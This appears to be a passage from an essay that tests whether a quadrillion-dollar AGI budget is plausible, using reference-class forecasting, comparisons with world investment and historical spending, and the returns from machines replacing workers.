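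A reference class that fits poorly can still set a minimum for an estimate. When a Swedish official asked for help estimating the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations, Flyvbjerg at first refused because hardly anyone had done it before. The official had noticed that consultants put the risk of overruns below the usual risk for roads and railways, which made no sense for slower, less familiar work. So the government used the transport figures as a minimum and planned to revise them later. By the same reasoning, a budget for AGI should allow for overruns at least as large as those of ordinary software projects.

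*The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article on the same research, suggests breaking an unfamiliar project into parts that do have precedents. This works well for much of an AGI programme. Data centres can be compared with other large buildings, and installing a finished system in a bank can be compared with other IT projects. The part without a precedent is finding a method that works, and the size of all the other parts depends on that method.

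### Could the world pay a quadrillion dollars?

We can test the quadrillion-dollar total without choosing a class of past undertakings by comparing it with what the world invests. The world produces $126.3 trillion a year by the IMF's figures and invests roughly 26% of it, or about $33 trillion. A quadrillion dollars would therefore take all of the world's investment for about thirty years, leaving nothing for houses, roads or replacing worn-out machines.

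| Yearly spending | Time to reach a quadrillion |
|---|---|
| $244 billion, NASA's peak share of American output | 4,100 years |
| $1 trillion | 1,000 years |
| 7% of world output, as in Britain's railway boom, with output growing by 3% a year | 50 years |
| All of today's world investment | 30 years |
| $1 trillion at first, growing by 50% a year | a little over 15 years |

AI spending has recently grown at about the rate in the last row, which makes that row look the most hopeful. But at that rate, annual spending would reach $130 trillion in the 13th year, more than today's world output, with over 60% of the total still to pay. In the 16th and last year, it would be $438 trillion. World output would have to be several times larger by then, and the only obvious way it could grow that much is as a result of the earlier AI spending.

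No government or company could take this on as one project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) puts the cost of the largest training run at $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far above the $60 billion projected earlier. It suggests that putting $1 trillion into a single project might be politically quite difficult, let alone $10 trillion. Mahoney's total is $1 quadrillion, a hundred times the larger sum.

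The railways avoided this problem because each profitable line helped to pay for the next. Suppose investors put $1 trillion into machines that replace workers, earn 20% a year after running costs, and reinvest all of it. Their holdings would reach a quadrillion dollars in 38 years without further outside money. Mahoney puts wages at $87 trillion a year. If machines costing a quadrillion dollars saved that amount, the return would be 8.7%, and at that rate the same growth would take 83 years. Most of the money would come from what employers now pay their staff, so the world wouldn't have to give up its houses and roads to raise it.

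Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations in which the gains from AI would justify investing far more than $500 billion in it. But it counts gains in what people can consume, and competition could pass most of those to customers, leaving investors with too little to reinvest. Investors would also have to buy the same capacity repeatedly, because an AI chip loses more than a quarter of its value in a year, whereas a railway line carries trains for decades.

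Returns would also fall as the machines spread. If Mahoney's quadrillion dollars buys five billion machines, each one costs $200,000. Before running costs, a machine that replaces a $60,000-a-year employee would pay for itself in a little over three years, so employers would buy those first. A machine that replaces a worker earning $5,000 a year would take forty years. Unless the price fell a long way, employers would keep that worker, and nobody would spend the full quadrillion.
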